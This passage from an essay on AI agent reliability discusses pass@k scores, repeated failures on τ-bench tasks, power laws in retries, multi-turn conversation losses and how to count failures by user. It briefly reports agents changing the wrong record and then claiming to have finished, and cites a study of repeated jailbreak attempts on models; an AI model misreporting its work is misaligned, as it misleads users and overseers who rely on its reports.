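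A buyer who looked only at pass@20 would choose Kimi-K3 over Claude Opus 5 for the business tasks, although Opus 5 completed nearly three times as many of them on all 20 tries. About 62% of Opus 5's failures came from 106 tasks that it failed on every try, compared with 14% from 31 such tasks for Kimi-K3. Trying again will usually help a Kimi-K3 user who notices the failure, but it will rarely help an Opus 5 user who has one of those 106 tasks.

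A failure can be hard to notice, because an agent sometimes changes the wrong record and then reports that it has finished. Li and colleagues also reset the business records before each try. A real customer whose agent has cancelled the wrong booking has to try again with that booking still cancelled, so pass@20 probably overstates how much retries help.

Some apparent failures come from errors in the test. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because the others had problems such as wrong answer keys or impossible requests. Li and colleagues removed broken and ambiguous tasks before testing, so most of the 106 are probably real failures. Testers should still check by hand any task that a model never completes.

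Scores are improving. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's shopping tasks on one try and fewer than 25% on all eight tries. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *τ-knowledge* (2026) that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on one try in the older domains. On Sierra's harder banking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 37.4% of the time on one try and 20.6% on all four tries. Sierra describes the second figure as more than double GPT-5.2's 9.3%. However, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the paper that introduced these tasks, reports 13.4% for GPT-5.2 with a different search tool, which would make GPT-5.5's score about one and a half times as high. The best one-try score on the banking tasks has since reached 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

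*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that newer models repeat their successes more often on every benchmark it covered except HealthBench, a set of health conversations.

Repeated runs on a benchmark may still make a product look more consistent than it is. Testers usually reach a model through its API, a connection meant for software, while most people use a website or an app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the two and found that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 95.9% for consistency between repeated runs of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, through the API, but 77.5% through the chatbot. Most other differences were much smaller, especially for Claude models.

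### Why extra tries help less and less

The mathematics of retries at a gate also applies to AI systems, with tasks in place of people. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 31% of its first tries at financial auditing tasks. If its tries had been independent, it would have failed all eight on about 0.009% of tasks. It actually did so on 13%, about 1,500 times as many. The results for two tries give a ρ of about 0.55, measured within tasks instead of within people. With that ρ, the earlier formula for repeated failure predicts 10%, which is reasonably close.

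Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain what happens with many more tries. They used records of small language models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and of people trying to get leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests. If tries at a problem are independent, the chance that all *k* fail shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. The records confirmed this for individual problems. But the average over all problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law:

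average failure ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the problems. (The exact law is for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate when failures are rare.)

If there is a 10% chance that ten attempts at one problem all fail, there is a 1% chance that 20 attempts all fail. If the 10% is instead an average over many problems and *b* is 0.5, reducing that average to 1% takes 1,000 attempts at each problem.

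The slow decline comes from problems that the model almost never solves. After *k* tries, the unsolved problems are mainly those with a success rate below about 1/*k*. If many problems have success rates close to zero, each doubling of *k* removes only a modest fraction of them. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law when the density of success rates *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), and that, under mild conditions, only a density of this shape produces one. One model in the second set of records, Llama 3 8B, was an exception consistent with the theory. Every harmful request eventually worked on it, so there were no requests with success rates near zero to slow the decline, and failure fell faster than a power law.

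The units in this research are problems and prompts, not people, so it gives no estimate of how many users a chatbot repeatedly fails.

### Trying again in the same conversation

In a benchmark, each attempt starts in a new conversation. But a person who gets a bad answer usually rephrases the question in the same conversation, so the model's input still includes the bad answer.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models do when information arrives gradually. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and elementary mathematics. For example, a problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs became five short messages, the last mentioning that some of the snowballs melt. An LLM playing the user revealed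 at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models and repeated every conversation ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

Performance was 39% lower on average when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for instance, fell from 93% to 46%. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so splitting the instruction itself caused little of the loss.

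Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of each model's scores across repeated runs of the same instruction. The 90th percentile was 16% lower than with complete instructions, while the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then built on their wrong answers.

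A smaller experiment on four of the tasks comes closest to testing a retry. The simulated user revealed the pieces one by one, then repeated all of them in a final message.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece at a time | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece at a time, then all of them again | 76.6% | 66.5% |

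GPT-4o ends up with the same complete information in the first and last rows, but it scored 14 points lower when a muddled conversation came first. A second try in the same conversation is therefore not independent of the first, even if the user's new message is perfect.

Real users seldom write perfect new messages. In the medical chatbot study, people who left out a key symptom often never added it. Rephrasing a question without the missing fact doesn't fix the cause of the failure. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier wrong answer, but it can't supply a fact that the user doesn't know is important. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the researchers advise asking the model to summarise all the requests and pasting the summary into a new chat. Checking the summary before pasting it helps keep out the model's wrong guesses.

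The Decoder reports that when Laban's team retested newer models, from GPT-5 onward, the drop was 33%, down from 39%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the original 39% was relative to the uncut instructions, while The Decoder describes the newer test as a comparison with the single-message list. Measured against that list, the original drop would have been about 36%. *TurnWise* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several messages than its single-message performance would suggest. Models released since then may have improved further.

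Training can close much of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that recovered 75–100% of the loss on mathematics problems, although the smallest model lost some accuracy on single messages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the problem is a misunderstanding between user and model, not a lack of ability. The experiment by Laban and colleagues partly supports this view, since the best runs remained fairly good.

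All of these results depend on artificial conversations. Few people reveal exactly one fact per message, although GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable even when the information came in two parts. However, the simulated users always eventually supplied everything the model needed and never changed their minds. Laban and colleagues think real losses are probably larger.

### From tasks to people

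None of these experiments shows whether systems keep failing for the same people. Suppose 1,000 users each bring 20 tasks to a chatbot, and it fails on 5% of the 20,000 tasks. The total is 1,000 failures however they are spread across users. If the chatbot fails on 80% of the tasks brought by 50 of the users, those 50 have 800 of the failures and the other 950 have 200.

| | Everyone fails 5% of the time | 50 users fail 80% of the time |
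|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users with no failures | 36% | 77% |
| Failures from the worst tenth of users | 29% | 87% |
| Users who fail at least half of their tasks | 0 | 50 |
| 95% margin of error for the 5% rate | ±0.3 points | ±1.1 points |

The margin of error is wider in the second case because the effective sample is only about 1,600 tasks instead of 20,000.

Benchmark results suggest one way a group of users with repeated failures could arise. Suppose users bring the benchmark's financial auditing tasks to Claude Opus 5.5. If each user always brings the same task, 13% of users will see it fail eight times out of eight. If every user picks a new task at random each time, only about 1 in 12,000 will. Real users fall between these cases, but an accountant who specialises in one kind of audit may be close to always bringing the same task. This estimate is inferred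 from task results and ignores differences in how people write.

Direct evidence on people is scarce. The closest is *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study in which people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria tried τ-bench's shopping tasks. Speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded less often than speakers of Standard American English, and the gap grew with age. These group averages do not show how the failures were spread among individuals.

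*MonitrLLM (2026)* collected users' own reports of their conversations with LLMs and classed 45 of 194 conversations as failures. It counted conversations, not users, so it doesn't show whether the failures happened to 45 people or to ten. The medical chatbot study can't show how failures were spread across users either, because each participant had at most two scenarios.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real people here. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike, cooperated more, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong.

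Researchers have measured how concentrated failures are among tasks and how failures differ between groups of people, but there seems to be no published measurement of how concentrated they are among individual users. They are probably concentrated to some degree, because people differ so much in language, knowledge and the tasks they bring, but it is unknown whether the worst-served 5% of users have 10% of the failures or 80%.

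### What an evaluation could report

Better measures of reliability may not fill this gap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve, such as how well an agent handles reworded instructions and how much damage its mistakes do. These are calculated over tasks and runs, not by user. The paper reports that reliability improved only slightly across 15 models, while accuracy rose much more.

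One of their measures, outcome consistency, shows why the unit matters. For a task at which the agent succeeds in a share *p* of runs, it equals (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On Princeton's airline leaderboard, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.69, while one with 78.5% accuracy has 0.50. The measure sensibly separates predictability from accuracy, but a user for whom the agent always fails would raise the score.

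Readers of a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, should check whether each reliability figure counts runs, tasks, conversations or people. An evaluation needs several more figures to describe how failures repeat for individual users.

- **Error rate with errors clustered by user.** The margin of error should treat each person's tasks as correlated, as in the last row of the table above.
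- **The worst tenth of users.** The report should give their failure rate and their share of all failures, corrected for bad luck in the same way as for a biometric system. In the example, luck alone gives them 29% of the failures.
- **Persistent failures.** These are users who fail at the same goal in separate conversations on different days. The report should also count those who never succeed at anything.
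- **Abandonment.** The report should count the users who stop, and record whether their last task failed.

Leaving out abandonment can make a failing product look better. Suppose 30 of the 50 worst-served users give up after the chatbot fails their first three tasks, while everyone else completes all 20. The log now contains about 610 failures in 19,490 tasks, so the failure rate falls from 5% to 3.1% even though the chatbot has not improved.

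A tester also needs to know why someone keeps failing. Giving all participants the same tasks, in random order, keeps the tester from mistaking harder tasks for difficulty with the chatbot. The tester can then ask participants to bring their own tasks, since some people are badly served in real use partly because they have unusual jobs. After a failure, a random half of participants could continue the conversation while the other half start a new one. If those who start a new one do much better, a clearer prompt to start again may help many of them.

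### Privacy and cost

Counting failures by user means linking a person's conversations, which may be about their health, debts or employer. A developer can reduce the privacy risk by replacing names with random codes, storing only the result of each task, and publishing the distribution of failures per user instead of individual records. Results for small groups need more care because a table showing one persistent failure among three Welsh-speaking users over 80 could identify someone.

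However, a serious drawback of storing only results is that most failures, according to *MonitrLLM*, can be recognised only by reading the conversation together with the user's note about what happened. An answer can look plausible and still be useless for what the person wanted. Grading by another LLM avoids showing the conversation to staff, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that LLMs often gave more favourable ratings than people did. It would be safer to ask a sample of users for permission to read their conversations and interview them, and to collect only counts from everyone else. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the report should give the refusal rate.

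Cost is a stronger objection to large human studies. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about $0.61 per task for an agent and a simulated customer. Laban and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their 200,000 conversations, or 2.5 cents each. If a task takes a person ten minutes and participants earn $15 an hour, the 20,000 tasks in the example would cost $50,000 in wages alone.

But a much smaller study can detect a serious problem. Having 200 people do ten tasks each would cost about $5,000 in wages. If 5% of users fail 80% of the time, the study will include about ten of them, and nearly all of those will fail at least half of their tasks. Someone who fails 1% of the time will almost never fail that many. The study is too small to find rarer problems reliably. If only 0.5% of users fail 80% of the time, there is a 37% chance that the study will include none of them.

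Reporting repeated failures is easier for developers with a product already in use, because their systems usually link conversations to accounts, so grouping known failures by account takes little effort. Most of the effort goes into finding which conversations failed. Developers can limit that effort by reviewing a random sample of accounts over several weeks instead of a random sample of conversations.
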